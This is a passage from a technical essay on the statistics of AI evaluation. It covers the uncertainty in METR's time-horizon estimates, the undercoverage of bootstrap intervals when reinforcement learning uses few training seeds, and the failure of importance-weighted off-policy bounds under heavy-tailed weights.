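The table shows how the intervals have grown for the most capable models. The first five rows come from the January 2026 release of the larger task suite by METR (2026), and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, whose author works at METR:

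| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

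The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, which takes about 30 hours. If a resample leaves out most of the long tasks that the model failed, the remaining data do little to constrain where the curve falls, and it may not cross 50% until far beyond the longest task. The upper limit matters more than the lower one for a risk assessment, and here it is too high for an evaluator to rule out that Opus 4.6 could do a week's work of 40 hours.

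Adding long tasks helps. The new suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, and this reduced the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But models soon became too capable for this suite as well, and METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

METR's intervals are wide, but METR is unusual in showing them. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, knew of no other AI report that used 95% intervals as error bars. Most companies that showed error bars plotted one standard error.

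### What the time-horizon intervals leave out

The bootstrap accounts only for the variation that its resampling reproduces. It treats the human time for each task as known, fits the same type of curve to every resample, and draws only on tasks already in the suite.

The human times are uncertain because few people attempted each task, and some lengths are only estimates. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 longest tasks. It calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. These errors also make the best models look better than they are, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated. METR estimated the size of this bias by adding more noise to the data and extrapolating back to zero noise. Correcting for it would lower the leading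 models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the final intervals by only 14%. But if all the human times were off in the same direction by the typical difference between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler also found that including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. This partly offsets METR's correction, so it is unclear whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

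The shape of the curve matters most for models whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results lowered the estimate because the few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Across the alternative curves METR tried, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%. METR found that reasonable choices generally gave estimates within the published intervals.

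Nguyen and Fithian found exceptions among older models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. For six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen task families better by all 12 measures they used. A bootstrap interval cannot reveal the error caused by fitting the wrong curve, because refitting that curve to a thousand resamples repeats the error each time.

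Another critique, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates the horizon for 80% success about tenfold because it ignores how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR's alternative curves often raised the 80% horizon, by up to 100%, so the size and even the direction of this error are disputed. The critique's author also treated human times as known, and acknowledges that this made the intervals too narrow.

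The last omission is how METR chose the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that determined the leading models' horizons in 2025. The bootstrap accounts for the small number of tasks, though like the cluster bootstrap it may undercover when only a few task families matter. But it assumes that new tasks would resemble the old ones, and METR acknowledges that it has no rigid rule for selecting them.

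METR's change of task suite offers a rough check on coverage. METR published old and new estimates for seven models, and six of the new estimates were inside the old intervals. The exception was a later version of GPT-4, whose horizon fell from 8.5 minutes (interval 4.0 to 16.1) to 3.6 minutes. This is weak evidence because the new estimates also have errors, and because the suites share most of their tasks, so their estimates should agree more closely than those from two independent suites.

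### METR's reply

In a January post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) largely agreed that readers overstate the precision of single estimates. The post's author wrote "we mean those error bars" about the wide interval for Opus 4.5, and had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a suite that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon. Readers cannot calculate the gain in precision from the published intervals, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. Using the same resampled tasks for both models would give an interval for the ratio of their horizons, as Miller's paired analysis does for differences in accuracy.

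METR's main defense is that the growth rate of the horizons matters more than any single horizon. The horizons range from seconds to hours, so even a twofold error hardly changes the slope. If every horizon were twice its true value, the trend would reach any given level one doubling time too early. For models released since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports this defense, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

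The defense is weaker if the error depends on task length. METR's author notes that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test a similar possibility, that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. The choice of tasks also affects the slope. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and its interval of 129 to 211 days barely includes the new estimate.

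In November 2026, METR published a new version of the time-horizon plot alongside *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks can lower the upper confidence limits, but they are also the hardest to time with human experts, so errors in the estimated task lengths may become a larger part of the uncertainty.

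## Reinforcement learning results from a few training runs

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and the resulting rule for choosing actions is its policy. Each of METR's time horizons describes one finished model, but reinforcement learning researchers usually make claims about a training method, so repeating the evaluation means training new agents. They train each agent with a different random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The seed affects the agent's initial network, the actions it tries and the situations it encounters. Because training takes a lot of computing, many papers rely on three to ten runs.

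Researchers test each trained agent in many episodes, which are complete attempts at the task. All of an agent's episodes depend on the same training run, so each run is a cluster. Suppose the trained agents break a safety rule in 20% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. Five runs with 200 episodes each give a standard error of 4.6 points. A researcher who treats the 1,000 episodes as independent would calculate 1.3 points, and the resulting 95% interval would cover the true average about 41% of the time. As with repeated attempts at the same tasks, more episodes per run would hardly reduce the true standard error.

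### How a bootstrap of five runs understates the spread

Using runs as the unit leaves a very small sample. Suppose a method should keep its average cost, a measure of unsafe behavior, below 25. Five runs have costs of 11, 14, 17, 20 and 28, with a mean of 18, and their squared deviations from the mean add up to 170. The unbiased variance estimate $s^2$ divides this sum by $n-1 = 4$, for a standard error of $\sqrt{42.5/5} = 2.9$. The bootstrap in effect divides by $n = 5$, which causes the same shortfall as in a cluster bootstrap with few clusters:

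$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{boot}}(\bar x) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{s^2}{n}$$

With five runs, the percentile bootstrap's variance is 80% of the unbiased estimate, which shrinks the standard error to 2.6. The bootstrap also lacks the t correction, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78 for five runs. The bootstrap interval for these costs runs from 13.4 to 23.6, while the t-interval runs from 9.9 to 26.1 and so includes values above the cost limit of 25.

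The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals if the scores of the runs are normally distributed:

| Runs | Percentile bootstrap | Mean ± 1.96 standard errors | t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 81% | 95% |
| 5 | 85% | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| 20 | 93% | 94% | 95% |

The bootstrap figure for three runs is exact. A resample consists entirely of the lowest run with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. Since this exceeds 2.5%, the interval always runs from the lowest run to the highest, as it did with two code repositories. For a symmetric distribution, it misses the true mean a quarter of the time. (The other bootstrap figures treat the resampled means as normal.)

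Real scores are often far from normally distributed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained one algorithm 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. For most games, the distribution of scores was skewed, had extreme values or had more than one peak.

The distribution of costs across runs can have two peaks when training occasionally fails. Suppose nine out of ten runs produce an agent with a cost near 10, and the tenth produces one with a cost of 200. The true average is 29, above the limit of 25. But 59% of experiments with five runs, and 35% of those with ten, include no failed run. The bootstrap interval and the t-interval then both lie close to 10, and the method looks safe. The t-interval corrects for uncertainty in the observed spread, but it can't account for failures that are absent from the sample.

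### False differences between identical algorithms

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) gave an early warning about comparing algorithms using a small number of runs. The researchers trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, a t-test over the course of training found a significant difference between the groups ($p = 0.0016$). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that false differences occur but not how often.

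Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often comparisons based on a few training runs give false positives. They took 42 runs of one algorithm on the same task, repeatedly drew two separate groups at random, and tested whether the groups differed. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, every significant result was a false positive, meaning the interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero. With five runs per group, the false-positive rate was about 10% for the percentile bootstrap and slightly above the intended 5% for Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. Colas and colleagues recommended Welch's test and advised against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

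A year later, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, raised that minimum to 50. They compared six tests on simulated scores with normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and on 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. The bootstrap's false-positive rate was high in every case unless there were more than about 40 runs. This agrees with the variance calculation, which for normal scores predicts false-positive rates of 12% with five runs per algorithm, 6.4% with 20 and 5.5% with 50. The rate falls gradually toward the nominal 5%, so the minimum number of runs depends on how far above 5% a researcher will accept.

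Welch's test was among the most robust, but its false-positive rate reached about 10% when one algorithm's scores were skewed and more spread out than the other's, even in large samples. Tests based on ranks, which researchers often recommend for non-normal data, did worse when only one of the two distributions was skewed. Their errors grew with the number of runs because the tests increasingly detected the difference in the distributions' shapes, even though their medians were equal.

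Reliable tests also miss many real differences when there are few runs. In the normal simulations with five runs per algorithm, Welch's test detected a difference of one standard deviation only 27% of the time. The bootstrap detected it 46% of the time, but only because it too often reports a difference when none exists. With 20 runs, Welch's test detected the difference 86% of the time.

### Combining runs from many tasks

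Few research groups can do 50 training runs on every task. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculate the interval for an algorithm's overall score on a set of tasks. They use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task. Every resample includes every task, so the interval applies only to those tasks.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the interquartile mean for the overall score. This is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled across all runs and tasks. A few extreme games can dominate an ordinary mean, and the median of the games' average scores varies a lot between experiments. In the paper's case study, a reasonably precise estimate of the median needed roughly 50 to 100 runs per game, and the interquartile mean needed far fewer.

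To check coverage, Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm 200 times on each game and treated the average over all 200 runs as the true value. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained that value. The stratified bootstrap had good coverage with ten runs per game but undercovered with three. Intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and many still had coverage below 95% with 30.

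Combining tasks removes only part of the bootstrap's error. With 26 games, the overall spread is estimated much more precisely, so the t correction hardly matters. But with $N$ runs per game, the bootstrap still understates the variance within each game by a factor of $(N-1)/N$. For an ordinary mean over many tasks, this limits coverage to about 89% with three runs per task, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Multiplying the interval's width by $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$ would correct this error.

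Drawing a large share of a limited pool of runs raises the measured coverage, as in Qiu's simulations. With ten of the 200 runs, the increase is less than a percentage point, but with 50 it would raise the coverage of a correct 95% interval to about 98%. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains their coverage figures above 95% for 50 or more runs.

The interquartile mean is a poor measure of safety if the worst runs matter most, because it discards the quarter of runs with the highest costs. In the example where one run in ten has a cost of 200, it would usually be close to 10, because the failures fall in that quarter. An interval for it could have perfect coverage and still give no information about the failures.

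### Intervals that include tuning

Researchers usually try many settings, such as learning rates, then train with the best ones on new seeds and compute an interval from those runs. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) objected that this interval leaves out the randomness of tuning. Another team repeating the whole procedure might choose different settings and get a result outside the interval. The interval can still be valid for the chosen settings, but not for the algorithm together with its tuning.

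Settings can have a large effect on results. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety limits, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) changed one setting that restricts how far each update can alter the policy. On a task where the agent pushes a block, this raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, so that they overtook a fourth method.

Jordan and colleagues treat the choice of settings as part of the algorithm. Each of their runs draws its settings at random from fixed ranges, so the variation between runs includes the effect of the settings. The score measures how well an algorithm works without tuning for each task, so it can be much lower than the tuned score and is less useful to someone who will tune the algorithm anyway.

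Jordan and colleagues tested several types of confidence interval by repeating an evaluation of four algorithms on nine simple tasks 1,000 times. The intervals for all four algorithms were supposed to contain their true values together in 95% of evaluations. At least one bootstrap interval missed in 11.2% of evaluations with ten runs per algorithm and task, 8.4% with 100 and 5.7% with 1,000. Intervals from a method with a mathematical guarantee never missed, but they did not detect any difference between algorithms even with 1,000 runs. Jordan and colleagues recommended 1,000 to 10,000 runs, which is feasible for their small tasks but not for training large networks.

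*Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger simulation, with eight algorithms, 14 tasks and about 334,000 runs of each combination. When all tasks were weighted equally, bootstrap intervals needed 50 to 100 runs per combination to reach their nominal coverage, far more than the ten that Agarwal and colleagues considered sufficient.

Much of this gap may come from the stricter standard. All eight intervals had to be correct at once, so the researchers divided the 5% allowed error by 112, the number of combinations. Each interval then depended on the extreme tails of the bootstrap distribution, which a small sample reproduces badly. A single 95% interval for an overall score needs fewer runs.

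### Safe reinforcement learning in 2026

Research on safe reinforcement learning usually gives an agent two signals: a reward to maximize and a cost for unsafe events, such as entering a hazard zone. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost at or below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^\pi \le d$$

Here $V^\pi$ and $C^\pi$ are the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$. A training method's violation rate is easiest to measure in simulated tasks of this kind, but the number of runs has stayed small. Among six papers from 2026, *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* used three seeds in its navigation test; *CAPSULE* and *PowerZooJax* used five; and CRAX, *SafeExplorer* and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* used ten.

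If scores are normally distributed, uncorrected intervals from these numbers of runs would have about 75% to 92% coverage. Costs and violation counts are often skewed, so actual coverage may be lower. These percentages do not apply to every paper, because some use other intervals or give none for their safety measures.

*PowerZooJax*, a benchmark for controlling electric power systems, gives bootstrap intervals for operating cost and reward. With five seeds, their coverage would be about 85%. For safety measures such as the rates of overloaded lines and voltage violations, it reports only averages, which don't show how much another set of runs might differ. *CAPSULE* reports the average and variance of violations over its five seeds, so a reader can compute a t-interval.

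*PowerZooJax* also compares methods by matching individual episodes. Its test randomly reverses the sign of each difference to see how large the average difference could be by chance. This treats the 10 to 50 episodes from one training run as independent evidence. If the test reversed the signs for whole runs instead, five runs would allow only 32 combinations. The smallest possible two-sided $p$-value would then be 2/32, or 6.25%, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

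The navigation test in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* shows how little a few training runs can establish. The paper counts an episode as a catastrophe if it incurs more than four times the allowed cost. The catastrophe rate was 12.7% for the new method and 13.2% for the standard one. The new method did better in four of six matched pairs, which came from three seeds at two training lengths. If the pairs were independent, two equally safe methods would produce a split at least this uneven 69% of the time. The paper calls the direction of the difference inconsistent.

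Pooling episodes across training runs can make a safety record look stronger than it is. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* tests ten trained agents per method in 1,000 episodes each and reports the share of all 10,000 episodes that were safe. If a method without a safety proof passed every episode, the rule of three would bound its failure rate at 0.03%, but only for those ten agents. Even if all ten agents were safe, up to 26% of future training runs could produce an unsafe one. The paper also reports the lowest safety rate of any single run, which would show a bad agent that might go unnoticed in the pooled share.

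*SafeExplorer* reports the interquartile mean of its agents' falls with bootstrap intervals. One of its comparisons uses only runs that learned the task and marks the others separately. On HalfCheetah, three of ten runs reached the required score, so an interval for successful runs would be based on three observations. The Wilson interval for the success rate is 11% to 60%.

### How many runs CRAX needed

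Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and measured how the 95% confidence intervals narrowed as they added seeds. Averaged over tasks, the interval extended above and below the mean by about 90% of its value with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, the figure was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

The drop from 40% to 22% suggests that these are t-intervals. For normal scores, going from three seeds to five would narrow a t-interval by nearly half, but an interval with the fixed multiplier 1.96 by only about a fifth. If they are t-intervals, they should have close to 95% coverage on tasks with roughly normal scores. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. On the hardest tasks, agents sometimes failed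 to learn a useful policy, and the t correction does little to prevent undercoverage in such cases. The study measured only the width of the intervals, not their coverage.

Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25, and they count the tasks on which each method is safe. This rule doesn't take the confidence interval into account. With a margin of 30%, a method with a measured cost of 22 would count as safe even though its interval extended to 28.6. Such close results are common because several methods are designed to use the permitted cost, and their costs stay near the limit under most settings. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the interval to be below 25.

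Problems with the formula also persist outside safety research. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors a "95% bootstrap confidence interval", although the formula involves no resampling. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same multiplier in its sample code, which would give 88% coverage with five normally distributed runs. For safety-critical tasks, it advises researchers to report the average of the worst outcomes, which includes the failures that an interquartile mean discards.

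Larger experiments are feasible when each training run takes little compute. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds for every variant and gives Wilson intervals for the probability that a new training run will succeed. If none of the 50 runs succeeds, the interval is 0% to 7.1%. The same calculation would work for a safety claim if it counted runs that produce an unsafe agent instead of runs that succeed.

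Training a language model 50 times would usually cost too much. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement takes 16 runs of each method if the improvement is 5 points, and 99 if it is 2 points.

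## Judging a new policy from data gathered by an old one

Researchers usually measure an agent's reward or cost by letting it act in a simulator. A hospital cannot test a new policy for dosing an anesthetic by letting it act on real patients, because a bad policy would harm them before the evaluation ended. Off-policy evaluation uses records of what an old policy did to estimate how well a new one would perform, so a developer can approve or reject the new policy before it acts. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lists patient diagnosis, automatic anesthesia and news recommendation among the applications that such safety concerns hold back.

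The developer often needs only one end of the confidence interval. If the 95% lower bound on the new policy's expected return (its average total reward per episode) is above a required level, the policy passes. The bound is wrong when it lies above the true value, which should happen in at most 5% of evaluations. Several of the main studies measure only this error rate. This rate can be very low even for a method whose two-sided intervals usually miss the true value.

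### The weight of an episode

An episode $\tau$ consists of states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ taken in them. Its probability depends on the policy $\pi$, which chooses the actions, and on the environment, which determines the states:

$$\Pr(\tau \mid \pi) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The importance weight is this probability under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one. The environment's terms are the same in both and cancel, which leaves a product of one ratio per step:

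$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The evaluator therefore needs to know how probable each policy makes the recorded actions, but does not need a model of the environment. The evaluator multiplies each episode's return by the episode's weight and averages the results to estimate the new policy's return. The estimate is correct on average if the old policy has some chance of taking any action that the new one might take.

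The weights average 1 over many episodes, but their variance can be enormous. If the ratios $\rho_t$ at different steps are independent and have the same distribution, the expected square of the product is the product of the expected squares:

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \left(\mathrm{E}[\rho_t^2]\right)^T - 1$$

The expected square is 1 if the policies are identical and greater than 1 otherwise, so any fixed difference between them makes the variance grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the old policy picks between two actions at random, and the new one picks the first with probability $p$. The ratios are then $2p$ and $2(1-p)$, and their expected square is $2p^2 + 2(1-p)^2$. The table gives the variance of the weight:

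| New policy's probability of the first action | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| 75% | 8.3 | 86 | 70,000 |
| 90% | 140 | 19,800 | 55 billion |
| 100% | 1,023 | 1.05 million | about $10^{15}$ |

If every episode has a return of 1, the number of episodes needed for a standard error of 0.1 is 100 times the variance in the table. For 50-step episodes, that is about 610 if the new policy picks the first action 60% of the time and about 7 million if it picks that action 75% of the time.

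Large weights can also be too rare to appear even in very large datasets. Thomas and colleagues recorded 100,000 episodes of a simplified Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 20 steps per episode, a weighted return could be as high as 2.5 billion. The largest they observed was about 316, and the average was 0.19.

### A ten-step example

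In the last row of the table, the new policy always picks the first action. Suppose every episode lasts 10 steps and has a return of 1, so the new policy's true return is 1. An episode recorded under the old policy has a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ if all ten random choices were the first action, which has a probability of 1/1,024. Otherwise its weight is zero.

With 500 recorded episodes, the probability that every weight is zero is $(1023/1024)^{500}$, or 61%. The possible results are:

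| Episodes with a nonzero weight | Probability | Estimated return | Normal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4% | 0 | 0 to 0, misses |
| 1 | 30.0% | 2.0 | −2.0 to 6.1 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 4.1 | −1.6 to 9.8 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 6.1 | −0.8 to 13.1 |
| 4 or more | 0.2% | 8.2 or more | 0.2 to 16.2 for four |

The normal interval contains the true value about 39% of the time. The percentile bootstrap does no better because, like the normal interval, it has zero width when all weights are zero. If returns can only lie between 0 and 1, even the intervals that contain the true value are useless, because nearly all of them include every possible return.

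Collecting more data helps slowly. Reducing the probability of an all-zero dataset to 5% takes 3,066 episodes, and the normal interval's coverage is still only about 80% at that size. The interval also misses when exactly one weight is nonzero, because it then ends at 0.99, below the true value. If episodes lasted 20 steps instead of 10, reducing the probability to 5% would take 3.1 million episodes.

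An evaluator can at least detect the worst cases. The weights should average 1, so an observed average close to zero shows that the data contain too few episodes like those the new policy would produce.

### Why lower bounds err less often than upper bounds

In the ten-step example, the normal 95% lower bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. This bound is wrong only when it exceeds the true return of 1, which requires at least four nonzero weights and happens in 0.2% of evaluations, although the two-sided interval from the same data and the same approximation misses the true return 61% of the time.

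Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) explain why in *Bootstrapping with Models*. Most weights are close to zero, which pulls the estimate toward zero. If zero is the lowest possible return, this makes the policy look worse than it is. This happens even when the policies differ only slightly. If the new policy picks the first action 60% of the time and episodes last 100 steps, at least half of the weights are 0.13 or less, although the average is 1. When a rare large weight makes the estimate too high, it also increases the standard error, which lowers the bound.

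The argument fails if returns can be negative. In Mountain Car, the car loses one point per step until it reaches its goal, so every possible return is below zero. Weights near zero pull the estimate up toward zero, which makes the policy look too good. In preliminary experiments, Hanna and colleagues found that bootstrap bounds on the original returns were overconfident. They therefore rescaled all returns to lie between 0 and 1, with 0 as the worst.

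The same problem arises when a safety evaluator measures harm directly. Suppose a return of 1 in the ten-step example means that the episode harmed someone. The evaluator wants an upper bound on the harm, but for a policy that causes harm every time, this bound is zero in 61% of evaluations. The evaluator can avoid this by scoring safe episodes 1 and harmful ones 0, then computing a lower bound on the share of safe episodes. For this policy, every score is 0, so the lower bound is correctly 0.

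When a return of 1 is good, this caution would lead a developer to reject even a perfect new policy almost every time, because the lower bound is zero or negative in about 99% of evaluations.

### When the variance is infinite

The weight in the ten-step example has a large but finite variance, so the normal approximation works with enough episodes. With continuous actions, the variance can be infinite. Suppose the old policy draws the force of a robot's push from a normal distribution, and the new policy uses the same mean but more than twice the variance. The new policy then chooses extreme forces so much more often than the old one that the weight's variance is infinite, even for a single step.

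Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the ordinary bootstrap of an average can fail when the variance is infinite. With finite variance, the distribution of the resampled averages approaches the true distribution of the error as the sample grows. With infinite variance and suitably regular tails, the bootstrap distribution remains random even in the limit, so two equally large samples can give quite different intervals.

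The cause is a few extreme values. Any one observation is missing from about 37% of resamples, appears once in another 37% and appears more often in the rest. With finite variance, this hardly matters in a large sample because no single observation contributes much to the average's error. With heavy tails, the largest value can dominate the error at any sample size, so the resampled average depends mainly on how often that value was drawn. Hall (1990) confirmed in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* that a few extreme values determine the bootstrap distribution in such cases.

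According to Hall, the bootstrap works even with infinite variance, as long as the average of a large sample is approximately normal. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2011) give the example of Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom.

Subsampling repairs this failure for large samples. Romano and Wolf (1999), in *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*, describe several versions, of which the most successful works as follows:

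1. Draw many subsets of $b$ observations from the $n$ available, without replacement, where $b$ is much smaller than $n$.
2. For each subset, compute the distance between its average and the full sample's average, and divide it by the subset's own standard error.
3. Find the value that 95% of these ratios do not exceed.
4. Use that value instead of 1.96 in the interval for the full sample.

Each subset is a sample of size $b$ from the true distribution, so extreme values occur in it as often as they should. The evaluator does not need to know how heavy the tail is. As the full sample size $n$ grows, $b$ must grow too, but more slowly.

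Romano and Wolf tested the method on 1,000 simulated samples of 100 observations for each of several Pareto distributions, in which the probability of exceeding $x$ is $x^{-\alpha}$. A lower tail index $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, and the variance is infinite if $\alpha$ is below 2. In the robot example, a new policy with $k$ times the old policy's variance gives weights with a tail index of about $k/(k-1)$. The second column of the table uses this relationship:

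| Tail index | New policy's variance / old policy's variance | Coverage, normal interval | Coverage, subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.1 | 80% | 92% |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 75% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 68% | 88% |
| 1.3 | 4.3 | 52% | 82% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 24% | 61% |

Subsampling recovers much of the lost coverage, but coverage remains below 95% in every row. Skewness causes much of the undercoverage. When Romano and Wolf simulated symmetric stable distributions with the same tail indices, the normal interval covered the mean at least 92% of the time. Importance weights cannot be negative, so all their extreme values are on one side, as in the Pareto samples.

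Cornea and Davidson (2012), in *A Parametric Bootstrap for Heavy Tailed Distributions*, found that subsampling can be quite unreliable unless the sample is very large. Their alternative estimates the heaviness and skewness of the tail and draws new samples from a distribution with those properties. It worked well in their simulations except when the tail index was close to 1 and the distribution was heavily skewed. Importance weights plausibly meet both conditions when the two policies differ a lot.

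Neither method helps if the sample contains no large weights. In the ten-step example, every subset of a sample of 500 zeros is also all zeros, so subsampling would leave the 61% of failures unchanged.

### Error rates for weighted returns

The team behind the Mountain Car data made the first systematic comparison in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). They computed 95% lower bounds using a concentration inequality, Student's t-test and the BCa bootstrap. The concentration inequality guarantees the error rate at any sample size but gives wide bounds. The BCa bootstrap is a version of the percentile bootstrap that corrects for bias and skewness.

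They first drew samples of 20 to 2,000 observations from a gamma distribution, with 100,000 trials. The concentration bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's error rate was well below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. The BCa bootstrap's error rate stayed around 5% at every sample size.

The gamma distribution is a much easier case than the weighted returns it was meant to resemble. Its standard deviation is 71% of its mean, whereas the weight in the ten-step example has a standard deviation 32 times its mean. The experiment also tested only lower bounds, where a long upper tail makes the t-test conservative, so we can infer little from it about upper bounds or two-sided intervals.

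The paper's other experiments used the bounds to decide whether to adopt new policies in a small grid world, in Mountain Car and in a simulation of online advertising based on company data. The algorithm made an error if it declared a policy safe when the policy's true return was below the estimated return of the original policy. The permitted error rate was 5%. The algorithm made no errors in the grid world or the advertising task, and its error rate in Mountain Car was below 0.6% for every type of bound.

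These figures do not measure the coverage of the bounds. The algorithm proposed only policies that it predicted would perform well, and a bound that is too high causes no error if the policy is better than the old one. A bound with poor coverage could therefore produce just as few errors. The experiments show why developers prefer approximate bounds. With the BCa bootstrap, the algorithm could approve improved policies after as few as 50 episodes, while the concentration bound needed several hundred in Mountain Car.

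Hanna and colleagues measured errors more directly, by generating new datasets and counting how often a 95% lower bound exceeded the new policy's true return. They used 400 datasets of each size for Mountain Car and 100 for CliffWorld, where the agent must steer around cliffs. They calculated the true return from a million simulated episodes. The error rates were close to or below 5%, but all the bootstrap methods could exceed 5% when a dataset contained only two episodes. With 100 datasets, a measured error rate of 5% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so the true error rate in CliffWorld could still be 8% or 9%.

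Hanna and colleagues also made importance weighting easier by repeating each chosen action for four time steps, which shortened the episodes to 100 decisions and reduced the variance.

Some of their methods used weighted importance sampling, which divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias. With a single episode, the weight cancels out and the estimate is the old policy's return; as the dataset grows, the estimate moves toward the new policy's return. A lower bound from a small dataset may therefore be too high if the new policy is worse than the old one. Hanna and colleagues point out that this is harmless if the only question is whether the new policy beats the old one, because the bias pulls the estimate toward the old policy's return but not beyond it. The bias is dangerous if the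 policy has to meet a fixed safety standard.

Two-sided intervals did much worse than lower bounds. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested several kinds on Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent slips at random and some moves end the episode. The old policy was the new one with 20% random noise in its actions, which cut the average return by about 70%. Across 200 datasets of each size, most intervals based on importance weights had coverage that was far too low or far too high. These included the bootstrap, the t-interval and two concentration bounds. This is consistent with the good results for lower bounds, since when a weighted estimate is usually too low, the interval misses mainly because its upper end falls below the true value.

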